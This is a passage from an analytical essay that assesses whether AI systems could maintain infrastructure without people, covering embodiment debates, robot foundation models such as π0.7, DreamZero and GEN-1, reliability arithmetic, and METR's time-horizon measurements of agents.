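Miller's main argument is that an agent must at least have a sense of being embodied. In Miller's account, acting means doing something with an outcome in mind and then comparing that outcome with what happens. This comparison needs feedback from a world outside the agent's mind. Throwing a ball in a dream therefore doesn't count as acting, because the dreamer's mind supplies both the throw and the result and so can never be wrong.

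On Miller's account, an agent does not need an actual body. A brain that spent its life in a computer simulation could still be an agent, as long as something other than the brain produced the simulation. Miller accepts that some AI models are already agents at a low level and argues that physical senses and limbs would raise that level.

The part about feedback concerns ability, because a system that never learns how its actions turned out can't correct them. The part about a sense of embodiment is harder to apply. A coding agent can predict that a program will pass a test, run the test and read that the program failed. If this counts as a sense of embodiment, ordinary software already has one. If it doesn't, the agent can work without one, and the only remaining question is whether to call what it does "action".

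Tan and Jaiswal also consider what would persuade people that a system is AGI. They point out that there is no agreed test, so people have to use their judgement, and that by 2023 neither superhuman chess nor passes in law exams had persuaded most of them. They expected most discerning AI researchers to withhold that judgement until a system had run a robot through long, uncontrolled trials in the real world. The AGI claims of September 2026 partly tested this prediction. Brockman and Huang accepted a model without a robot as AGI, but many specialists remained unconvinced.

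In the same paper, Tan and Jaiswal argue against leaving movement to robotics and limiting AGI to the mind. By that reasoning, they write, one could also remove vision and language, until only abstract planning was left. They also doubt that planning can do without physical knowledge, because a route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can bear the load. Their warning about abstraction is fair, but a planner can get the height of a ceiling from a drawing.

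All these papers use "embodiment" broadly. Tan and Jaiswal include engagement with a virtual environment, and Paolo and colleagues include the router. By these definitions, a program playing ARC-AGI-3 has a body, and hardly anyone would deny that general intelligence needs one. The claim is more substantial if "body" means something physical that could lift a turbine casing, but the mathematical results of 2026 count against that version.

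### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and board games fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us even though they are extremely complicated. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so we are not very good at it and find it hard.

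A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, while clearing a dinner table was still a research problem for robots. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, LeCun notes that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

LeCun (2026) has since repeated the comparison with a cat, writing in a post on X on 4 July that there are still no robots "nearly as smart as a house cat". He wrote that there are also no cars that learn to drive in a few hours of practice, as a teenager does, and no domestic robots that can do what a ten-year-old does when first asked. DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”* reports that he made the comparison with a rat when speaking to the BBC.

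It's hard to say what would prove him wrong, since he doesn't list what a cat can do. The teenager also has about sixteen years of experience seeing and moving before the first driving lesson. And matching a cat's abilities wouldn't be enough to run the power station. Still, his complaint is about performance, so better robots could answer it, and it matters directly to whether an AI could repair its own hardware.

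LeCun does not think that intelligence needs a body, although his views are easily mistaken for that position. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up AMI. A world model predicts how a situation will develop, and it can learn much of this by watching. Tan and Jaiswal remark that LeCun's work on world models barely mentions embodiment as a requirement. His favourite example is a pen balanced on its tip. A toddler knows that it will fall but not which way, whereas a language model, he says, would make a single prediction that is probably wrong. This understates what language models can do, since they compute probabilities for many possible continuations and can reply that the direction is unpredictable. The problem is more serious for a system that tries to predict every detail of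 a video. LeCun's design discards the unpredictable details and predicts the rest.

Moravec's paradox rests on hand-picked examples. Nobody has tested a fair sample of human tasks to see whether the ones that evolved earlier are harder for machines. Computers became good at recognising faces and speech, though both are ancient human abilities. A rival explanation for why machines reason better than they handle objects is that the internet holds vast amounts of written reasoning and almost no data on physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet bolt.

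If skills are hard to copy because they evolved long ago, robots may lag for a long time whatever their makers do, but if the problem is missing data, the gap should shrink as companies collect it. A 2025 result from Meta slightly favours the missing-data explanation. According to the summary in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025), the model V-JEPA 2 learned mainly from web-scale data, plus a small amount of data from robots. It then planned how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories where it had never trained. This is thin evidence about repair work, because moving an object across a table is much easier than freeing a seized bearing.

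## Testing what robots can do

In the leading companies' papers from 2025 and 2026, robots fold shirts, make espresso and assemble boxes, usually with two arms that each end in a two-finger gripper. These tasks are easier than repairing a turbine, but they involve soft or awkward objects that a factory robot can't handle by repeating a fixed movement. How much these demonstrations show about whether an AI could operate without people depends on details that promotional videos leave out, such as whether the robot had been in the room before, how many attempts failed and whether a person was controlling it.

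### From camera images to joint movements

Engineers make a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a model that already connects pictures with words and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The original training lets it find "the largest plate" in a photograph, and the robot recordings teach it to reach for the plate. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a current example from the company Physical Intelligence. With about five billion weights, π0.7 is small by the standards of language models. It works in a cycle:

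1. Cameras on the robot's front and wrists take pictures. The model receives these, up to six frames from the preceding seconds, and the angle of every joint.
2. It also receives text, such as the task "peel vegetables" and the next step "pick up the peeler", along with the speed and quality wanted.
3. The vision-language part, which has four billion weights, turns all this into a large set of numbers that represent the scene and the instruction.
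4. A smaller network, the action expert, uses those numbers to produce 50 sets of joint positions. On a robot that moves 50 times a second, they cover one second.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 sets while a simple controller drives each motor towards its target. Then the cycle starts again with new pictures.

Engineers call the 50 sets of positions an action chunk. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, explains that a large network is too slow to run before every tiny movement, so one run has to cover many of them. But the robot doesn't react to what it sees until the next chunk begins. With π0.7 the wait is 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, which hardly matters when the robot is folding a shirt but could matter a lot when a turbine casing starts to slip.

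The robot also keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk, which takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds. Ai and her colleagues prepared the model for this by simulating delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training. The model runs on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, so a robot of this kind depends on the same chip factories as a language model.

### Tokens and flow matching

A VLA can produce movements the way a language model produces words. Engineers divide each joint's range into small intervals, give each interval a token, and train the model to predict one token after another. This is simple but slow. Two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, need 14 numbers per step, so a chunk of 50 steps takes 700 tokens. A method called FAST compresses the sequence so the model has fewer tokens to predict, as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

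Flow matching produces the whole chunk at once, by starting from random numbers and gradually correcting them. In training, the software takes a true action *a* from a recording, draws a random number *e*, and mixes the two in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

mixture = t·a + (1 − t)·e

The network sees the mixture, *t*, the pictures and the instruction, and learns to predict

a − e

which is the direction from the noise to the true action. Suppose an elbow should turn 30 degrees and the random number is −10. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × (−10) = 0, and the right output is 30 − (−10) = 40. When the robot is working, there is no true action to look up, so the software starts from fresh noise and follows the network's predictions in small steps. From −10, four steps of a quarter of 40 each lead to 0, 10, 20 and finally 30. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which extends the method to a model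 with 552 billion weights, uses four steps, and π0.7 uses five. The large vision-language part runs only once per chunk, and only the small action expert repeats.

The random start helps when there is more than one good way to do something. For example, half the recordings might pass a mug on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output the movement directly, with the smallest average squared error, would average the two routes and hit the mug. Flow matching also moves toward the middle at first, since both routes are still possible. But once the mixture drifts a little to the left, it fits the left-hand recordings better, and the later steps follow those. A model that outputs tokens also avoids the mug, because it gives each option its own probability.

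π0.7 uses both tokens and flow matching, although *Frontier Systems for the Physical World* (Hsu, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that flow matching and similar methods have displaced tokens because they produce smoother movements. The model's vision-language part learns by predicting FAST tokens, which make training more stable, while the action expert learns by flow matching and alone controls the robot.

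### Planners and predicted video

A model fast enough to steer an arm is usually too small to plan a long job well, so many companies pair a slow planner with a fast controller. According to Hsu, Nvidia's GR00T N1, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix all use some version of this design. In π0.7, the planner turns "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". Words alone don't specify how to hold a handle, so a separate image model can then generate a picture of what the cameras should see once the step is going well, such as the gripper closed around the handle. It generates a new picture at least every four seconds.

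World-action models rely on prediction even more. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary VLAs by what they produce, which is future images of the scene as well as movements. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built Nvidia's DreamZero from a model that had learned to generate video from a vast number of clips. The idea is to split the problem in two:

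P(video, actions | past) = P(video | past) × P(actions | past, video)

The first factor is the probability of a particular future, such as a hand pulling a shoelace loose. The second is the probability of the joint movements that would produce it, which is much easier to work out once the video is given. DreamZero uses one network for both. After each chunk, the software replaces the predicted frames with real ones from the cameras, so errors in the predicted video don't build up.

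Most of DreamZero's failures came from the video it predicted. If the model predicted a bad grasp, the robot carried it out, so better video models should produce better robots. The model needs a lot of computing power. A simple version on one chip took 5.7 seconds to produce each chunk of output, and Ye's team needed many shortcuts and a newer chip to cut this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven chunks a second.

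### Where the training data come from

Robots have no store of recorded movements to match the internet's text, so companies have to create one.

The most direct way to collect robot training data is teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot while a computer records the images and joint positions. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's work. Operators tend to be slow because they can't feel what the gripper touches and they see its movements with a delay. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained *π0* on over 10,000 hours of robot data. Ye and colleagues used only about 500 hours for DreamZero, recorded in 22 places including homes, supermarkets and offices, and favoured variety over repetition.

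Recordings of people doing things with their hands are cheaper than robot data. DreamZero's performance on unfamiliar tasks rose by more than 42%, relative to its earlier level, with 12 minutes of video of humans or 20 minutes of video of a different robot. The start-up Generalist has gone furthest in this direction. Its *GEN-1* describes a model that needed about an hour of robot data for each task. The model's initial training used no robot data, only half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore while doing everyday jobs. Video alone, by contrast, doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping.

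Simulation replaces human labour with computing, and a simulated robot can drop a thousand bearings without breaking any. Hsu expects simulation to transform the cost of training. But as with simulated turbines, the robot can learn only the physics that people built into the simulation.

A robot can also learn from its own attempts. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained robots this way on tasks involving espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes. A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained before the task would be finished. If it estimated 400 steps before a grasp and 300 after it, and the grasp took 50 steps, the robot was 50 steps ahead of the estimate. The training software labelled movements that did well on this measure "positive" and then prompted the robot for positive movements only. This method can connect a failure with an earlier mistake, which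 imitation alone can't do. In Hsu's example, a robot picks up the coffee holder at a slightly wrong angle and fails several steps later, when the holder won't fit into the machine.

On espresso and mixed laundry, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and more than halved the failure rate. Ai and colleagues later trained π0.7 on the same attempts, including the failures. They labelled the attempts for speed, quality and mistakes so that the model could learn from poor ones without copying their flaws. Without the labels, adding more of the poorer laundry recordings could make the robot perform worse.

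If everyone died, existing recordings would survive, but only simulation and the robot's own attempts could provide new data. In the π∗0.6 experiments, however, expert operators watched some of the attempts and took over when things went badly, and the software always counted their corrections as good movements. An evaluator would want to see the same improvement without human supervision or corrections.

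### Results on practised tasks

Generalist claims the highest success rates. On tasks such as folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, GEN-1 averaged 99%, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for a model without the initial training on human activity. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. The company ran these tests itself and doesn't report how many attempts the percentages are based on.

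The paper reports long runs without human intervention, which can be checked against the 99% success rate. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.99, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ.

| Task | Successes in a row | Chance of such a run at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 42% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 37% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 13% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 13% |
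| Packing blocks | 1,800 | About 1 in 70 million |

The runs with shirts, phones, boxes and vacuums are roughly what a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would achieve if the company picked its better runs. The robot must be far more reliable than that with blocks, where it succeeded 1,800 times without a failure. If that run wasn't chosen from many, we can be 95% confident that the robot fails at this job less than once in 600 attempts. Generalist admits that not all the tasks it tried reach 99%, and that some jobs would need higher success rates or speeds than GEN-1 can manage.

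The runs were also short compared with what self-sufficiency requires. GEN-1 sorted car parts into kits for more than an hour without help. At the same level of confidence, an hour without interventions is consistent with a true rate of up to three interventions per hour. To show that a robot needs help less than once a month, an evaluator would have to watch it work for about three months without intervening.

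*Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, shows a robot doing a more varied job. The robot walks around a full-sized kitchen and unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, with no resets or human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* counts 61 consecutive actions, including closing a drawer with a hip and lifting the dishwasher door with a foot because both hands were full. Using the whole body like this is impressive, since older humanoids had to stop walking before they could grasp anything. But one successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeded at 99% of its actions would get through all 61 more than half the time.

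### Unfamiliar rooms, tasks and bodies

A machine that repairs a power station can't practise every repair a thousand times first, so tests in new settings matter more than the 99% figures. Robots score much lower in those tests.

Ai and her colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it 14 sets of instructions with three to six steps each. It followed them considerably better than the company's earlier models. Across their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks the model had trained on and between 60% and 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. The researchers say they can't be sure which tasks are truly new, because the training data are so large that they may include related skills.

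Their most interesting experiment moved a skill from one body to another. The company had recorded shirt folding on small, light arms. It then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms, for which it had no laundry data. The robot succeeded 80% of the time. It gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of the small arms had tilted the gripper. Such transfer would be very valuable for a population of machines, because a skill learned on a cheap arm might carry over to one strong enough to lift a casing.

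Nvidia's tests of DreamZero show more fully how far robots still have to go. The tests used two kinds of robot, the two-armed AgiBot G1 and the single-armed Franka, and compared DreamZero with GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence. The "progress" score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Test in unfamiliar places | Attempts | DreamZero | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
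| AgiBot, familiar tasks: progress | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks: progress | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, new tasks: progress | 40 | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, new tasks: complete success | 40 | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The last two rows describe the same attempts, in which DreamZero earned about half the available marks but finished only nine of 40 tasks. Part marks help researchers see whether a method is improving, but a half-fitted bearing is no use in a turbine. Part marks can also reward the wrong behaviour. The rival models often earned them by reaching for an object and trying to pick it up, whatever the instruction was.

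Each of these companies chose its own tasks, objects and pass marks, so the figures can't be ranked. Outsiders can test some of the models themselves, though. Ye and colleagues released DreamZero's weights and the code to run it on RoboArena, a public benchmark that uses real robots, and on two simulated benchmarks. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a trial service that lets outside users adapt its latest models and run them on their own robots. This should be a better test than any in the papers, because customers will bring jobs that the company didn't select.

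Real deployments are an even harder test, and there is less evidence from them. The box assembly task in the π∗0.6 experiments came from a factory job that includes labeling the box and placing it in a crate. Hsu reports that the same model folded 50 unfamiliar types of garment in real homes and ran for hours without intervention. Generalist has begun giving selected partners access to GEN-1 and says that it makes a broad range of tasks commercially viable. None of this evidence yet shows how many robots are at work, how many hours they run or how many people look after them.

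### Who was steering?

When a robot moves smoothly around a kitchen, a person may be controlling it by hand or telling it what to do, or its own software may be directing it. The π0.7 experiments include all three cases, but only the last counts towards self-sufficiency.

A human drove the arms in the comparison for the shirt-folding test. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours at the controls, each tried three times to fold a shirt with the large arms, which they had never used for that job. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, almost the same as the robot's 80%. The match is looser than it looks. With 30 attempts, the operators' true rate could easily be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. (No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so the scoring or the number of attempts must differ somewhat from the description.)

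π0.7 could press the plunger of a coffee press or wipe a pair of headphones without any recordings of those tasks, but it needed spoken guidance for longer new ones. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because it couldn't plan the steps. It could carry them out when a person stood by and gave instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

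The researchers then trained the planner on transcripts of this coaching. On five tasks, the robot afterwards did about as well alone as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to operate its arms to teach it. This reduced the human help needed, but a person still had to coach the robot through each new job once. A language model that had read the air fryer's manual might be able to do this coaching, and an evaluator could test that by replacing the human coach with one.

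People also do less visible work in these experiments. Somebody puts the crumpled shirt back, recharges the robot and judges whether the fold was neat enough. A fair test would count all this work, including any help from a remote operator between attempts.

### Five hundred grasps

Suppose the station's repair robot has to make 500 grasps to strip down a turbine, replace the bearing and put everything back. It gets each one right 99.5% of the time, which is better than the average in Generalist's tests. If the errors are independent and the robot can't correct them, the chance of finishing is

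0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

It would complete about one repair in twelve. It would average two and a half errors per repair, any of which could leave the turbine in pieces.

If the robot can notice and fix nine out of ten bad grasps, only 0.05% of its grasps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or 78%. A robot without that ability would finish only 61% of the time, even if it made a fifth as many errors, with 99.9% of grasps correct. Recovery therefore matters more than the share of grasps that are correct at first, and evaluators should deliberately cause errors to see how the robot responds.

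Current robots can recover from some errors. When a washer slips in GEN-1's gripper, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, push it partly into its slot to turn it, or use the other hand. Black and his colleagues explain that a robot trained only on recordings of perfect work doesn't see how to recover from mistakes, because those recordings contain hardly any. They therefore trained first on a broad collection of uneven quality and then on a smaller set of excellent demonstrations.

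The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which isn't quite true of machinery. If a bolt is too corroded to grip, the robot will probably fail on the tenth try as well as the first. Some errors, such as dropping a tool into the turbine, also can't be undone. Progress on the remaining fraction of a per cent may be hard to predict too. Timothy B. Lee says that Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to tell how long reaching 99.99% would take.

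### Brains or bodies

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether software or hardware does more to limit how useful robots are today. Cotra thinks cognition is the larger obstacle, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, today's humanoids would become much more useful as soon as somebody installed a better model. Lee thinks the robots' bodies fall short. He points out that dancing, which people find hard, is fairly easy for a robot, whereas picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

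The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made the strongest version of the argument about hands. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, summarises it as the claim that human touch is so complicated that we don't have sensors to record the signals behind our dexterity. If so, no amount of video will help, because video doesn't contain the most important information. The usual reply is that a robot doesn't have to copy the human hand. Self-driving cars have cameras that are worse than eyes in some ways, but they compensate with radar and laser range-finders. A robot could similarly combine a pressure sensor with infrared.

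The results of 2026 partly support this reply. π0.7 folds laundry and locks a coffee holder into an espresso machine using only cameras and joint positions, with no sense of touch in its fingertips. Wrist cameras evidently replace much of what a person would feel, but they can't replace all of it. Hsu notes that a robot can't tell a firm grasp from one that is about to slip by vision alone. The problem would be worse inside a turbine casing, where the gripper may block the camera's view of the bolt and the robot has to sense whether the thread has caught.

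Teleoperation can help show whether a robot's body or its software is causing a failure. The body is good enough if an expert driving the robot can do a task that the software can't. If the expert also fails, the body or the controls are at fault, and better software may not help much. In the shirt-folding test, experts and software both failed about a fifth of the time at a job most people can do by hand. This suggests that the arms were at fault, although the operators were also new to them and couldn't feel the cloth.

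DreamZero's results suggest instead that software is the limit. People had already performed its familiar tasks by controlling the same type of robot to produce the training data, yet the software made only 62.2% progress on those tasks in new places. GEN-1's improvement from 64% to 99% also seems to have come from a better model, because Generalist describes the comparison with its predecessor as like for like. Cotra therefore seems right about most of the everyday tasks in these tests, where the hardware can do more than the software yet achieves with it. Brooks and Lee may well be right about the finest handwork, which the tests hardly cover because the grippers have only two fingers.

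### Wear and production

Lee's other objection, that robots lack the human body's endurance, would hold even if their software were perfect. He contrasts the body, which works for decades and heals its own cuts, with a hypothetical prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth buying, however clever it was. He suspects that matching the body's endurance might require a different kind of technology, just as we can build an airliner but not a machine that lands on a branch as efficiently as a bird.

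A useful measure of whether robots could maintain themselves would be the hours a robot works between breakdowns, together with the labour and parts each repair takes. Success rates don't measure this. If a robot ran for 168 hours and another robot then took eight hours to fix it, repairs would use about 5% of the fleet's working time, which is tolerable. If the repair took 168 hours, the fleet would do nothing but repair itself. The tests above lasted minutes or hours, which is too short to show which case is closer to the truth.

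Lee expects firms to keep a person for the last part of each job, which would also affect robot production. If buyers choose simpler machines and have someone put the box of parts beside each machine, fewer buyers will need humanoids, the only type of robot that could take over the person's share of the work.

Cotra believes companies now produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and she uses 10,000 a year as a rough working figure. She says these robots are not very useful yet. If output doubled every year from that level, it would pass 100 million a year after a little more than 13 years. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, so they roughly agree on the speed of growth. Cotra thinks they disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

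## Testing the pursuit of goals over long periods

A robot that can fit a new bearing still needs an agency layer to decide when to make the repair, put the steps in order and carry on if a bolt shears. At the hydroelectric station, the agency layer would have to keep doing this for years.

Agents work by repeating a loop. During a bearing repair, one round might go like this:

1. Observe. The model receives the latest gauge readings and its own notes.
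2. Plan. It writes or revises a list of steps, beginning with closing the sluice.
3. Act. It issues the command that closes the sluice.
4. Check. It compares the new readings with its prediction that the flow would drop to zero within four minutes.
5. Record. It notes that the sluice is closed and that the casing comes next.

Simple harnesses combine some of these steps, but in any arrangement errors carry forward through the loop. If the flow gauge is stuck at zero, for example, the model records that the sluice is closed, and every later step relies on that record. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

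### How METR measures a time horizon

METR grades agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length means the time a skilled person needs. It paid specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gives an AI agent six tries at each task and fits a curve of this form:

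P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can run by itself, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need far less time.

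*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks.

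On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with longer tasks. Its main results, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, are that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

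In an independent check, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times people took to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizon estimates were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would lengthen or shorten them by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

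*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings on METR's chart needn't be equal steps in ability, so it is risky to extend the line to tasks that take years.

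### The arithmetic of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in 2025. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every hour. Then

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With a horizon of 16 hours, the chance of finishing a 40-hour task is 2^(−2.5), or 18%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of getting through a year unattended is 2^(−547.5), or about 10⁻¹⁶⁵. A horizon of 40 hours would raise this to about 10⁻⁶⁶, which is still far too low for running a power station unattended.

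Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 when t = 0.32h. The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. The table's GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results. The Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, before a correction lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failure were constant | 80% horizon measured |
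|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | About 4 h |

Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply, given their 50% horizons, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar, with a 50% horizon of 64 hours, and the other half are unfamiliar, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours. The 50% horizon for all the tasks together is about 12 hours. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but the true one is 2.7 hours, because the agent fails many of the unfamiliar tasks even when they are short.

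METR's data fit this explanation. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again would help.

The same pattern makes Ord's model too pessimistic about long tasks, since the tasks where an agent gets through the early hours tend to be ones it can do. METR's curve has a longer tail. If Mythos Preview has horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, then k is 1, and the chance of finishing a 40-hour task is 29%, compared with 18% on Ord's model. For a task of 8,760 hours, the chance is about 1 in 550, which is far too low for running a station but more than 10¹⁶⁰ times higher than on Ord's model. Neither model's estimate for a year-long task is reliable as a forecast, because METR had no tasks close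 to that length to fit a curve to.

### Catching mistakes

Much of a year's work at the station consists of short, separate tasks, so the year shouldn't be treated as one task of 8,760 hours. METR likewise counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the machine misreads a thermometer on Tuesday and reads it correctly on Wednesday, the error does little harm. The year's work fails only if an error does lasting damage before anyone or anything notices it.

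Noticing and repairing errors is therefore the ability to test, as it was with the repair robot's grasps. Suppose an agent repairs a share r of the errors that would otherwise end the job. On the constant-failure model, its horizon becomes

h / (1 − r)

An agent with an even chance of lasting 16 hours would have to repair 99.8% of the errors that would otherwise make it fail to have an even chance of lasting a year. Even odds are far too low for a power station. To have a 99% chance of lasting a year, the agent would need an even chance of lasting 69 years.

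*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

In a population of machines, one agent could check another's work, but this helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If two checkers each independently missed 10% of errors, 1% would get past both. Copies of one model, however, are likely to miss the same errors. If a stuck gauge wrongly shows that a sluice is closed, a copy reading the same gauge will probably agree, whereas a pressure sensor further down the pipe could show that the sluice is open.

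An evaluator could directly measure how well an agent notices and repairs faults by planting some during a long job, such as a gauge that sticks, a delivery that never arrives and a false entry in the agent's notes. For each fault, the evaluator would record whether the agent noticed it, how long that took, whether the repair held and whether a person gave a hint. The most useful result would be the number of lasting errors per month of operation, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

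### Results on real work

Agents do much worse on companies' real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Here too, agents did better on long tasks than they would if their failure rate were constant over time. At a constant rate, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks would succeed on 0.46², or 21%, of six-hour tasks, which is less than the 35% reported.

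The type of work mattered as well as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The monitoring result is encouraging for power stations, where much of the work is watching for faults, but the success rate is still too low to leave an agent in sole charge of a turbine.

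In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such data discredit the famous charts. He calculates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap of at most about tenfold, because an expert who knows a project works faster than the newcomers it timed.

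Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of any employee's work, but it is less informative about endurance. If a fifth of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password, the 80% horizon drops to almost nothing, even if the agent can do many day-long jobs. An agent that succeeds at nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks clearly isn't limited to 16 minutes of work. His claim that these agents are unreliable still holds, and it matters because an unattended station depends on reliability.

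Models also fall short on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account of the November update, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because the results of such work are hard to check, which makes it hard to train models to do it well.

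In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reached a similar conclusion. She gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

A self-sufficient population would have to make decisions whose results take years to appear, such as which mine to open and when to replace an old electrical transformer instead of repairing it again.

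### Running a shop

Running a small business tests many of these abilities together, and the bank balance is a simple score. In 2025, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. None of this is difficult on any one day, but a run can last for months of simulated time.

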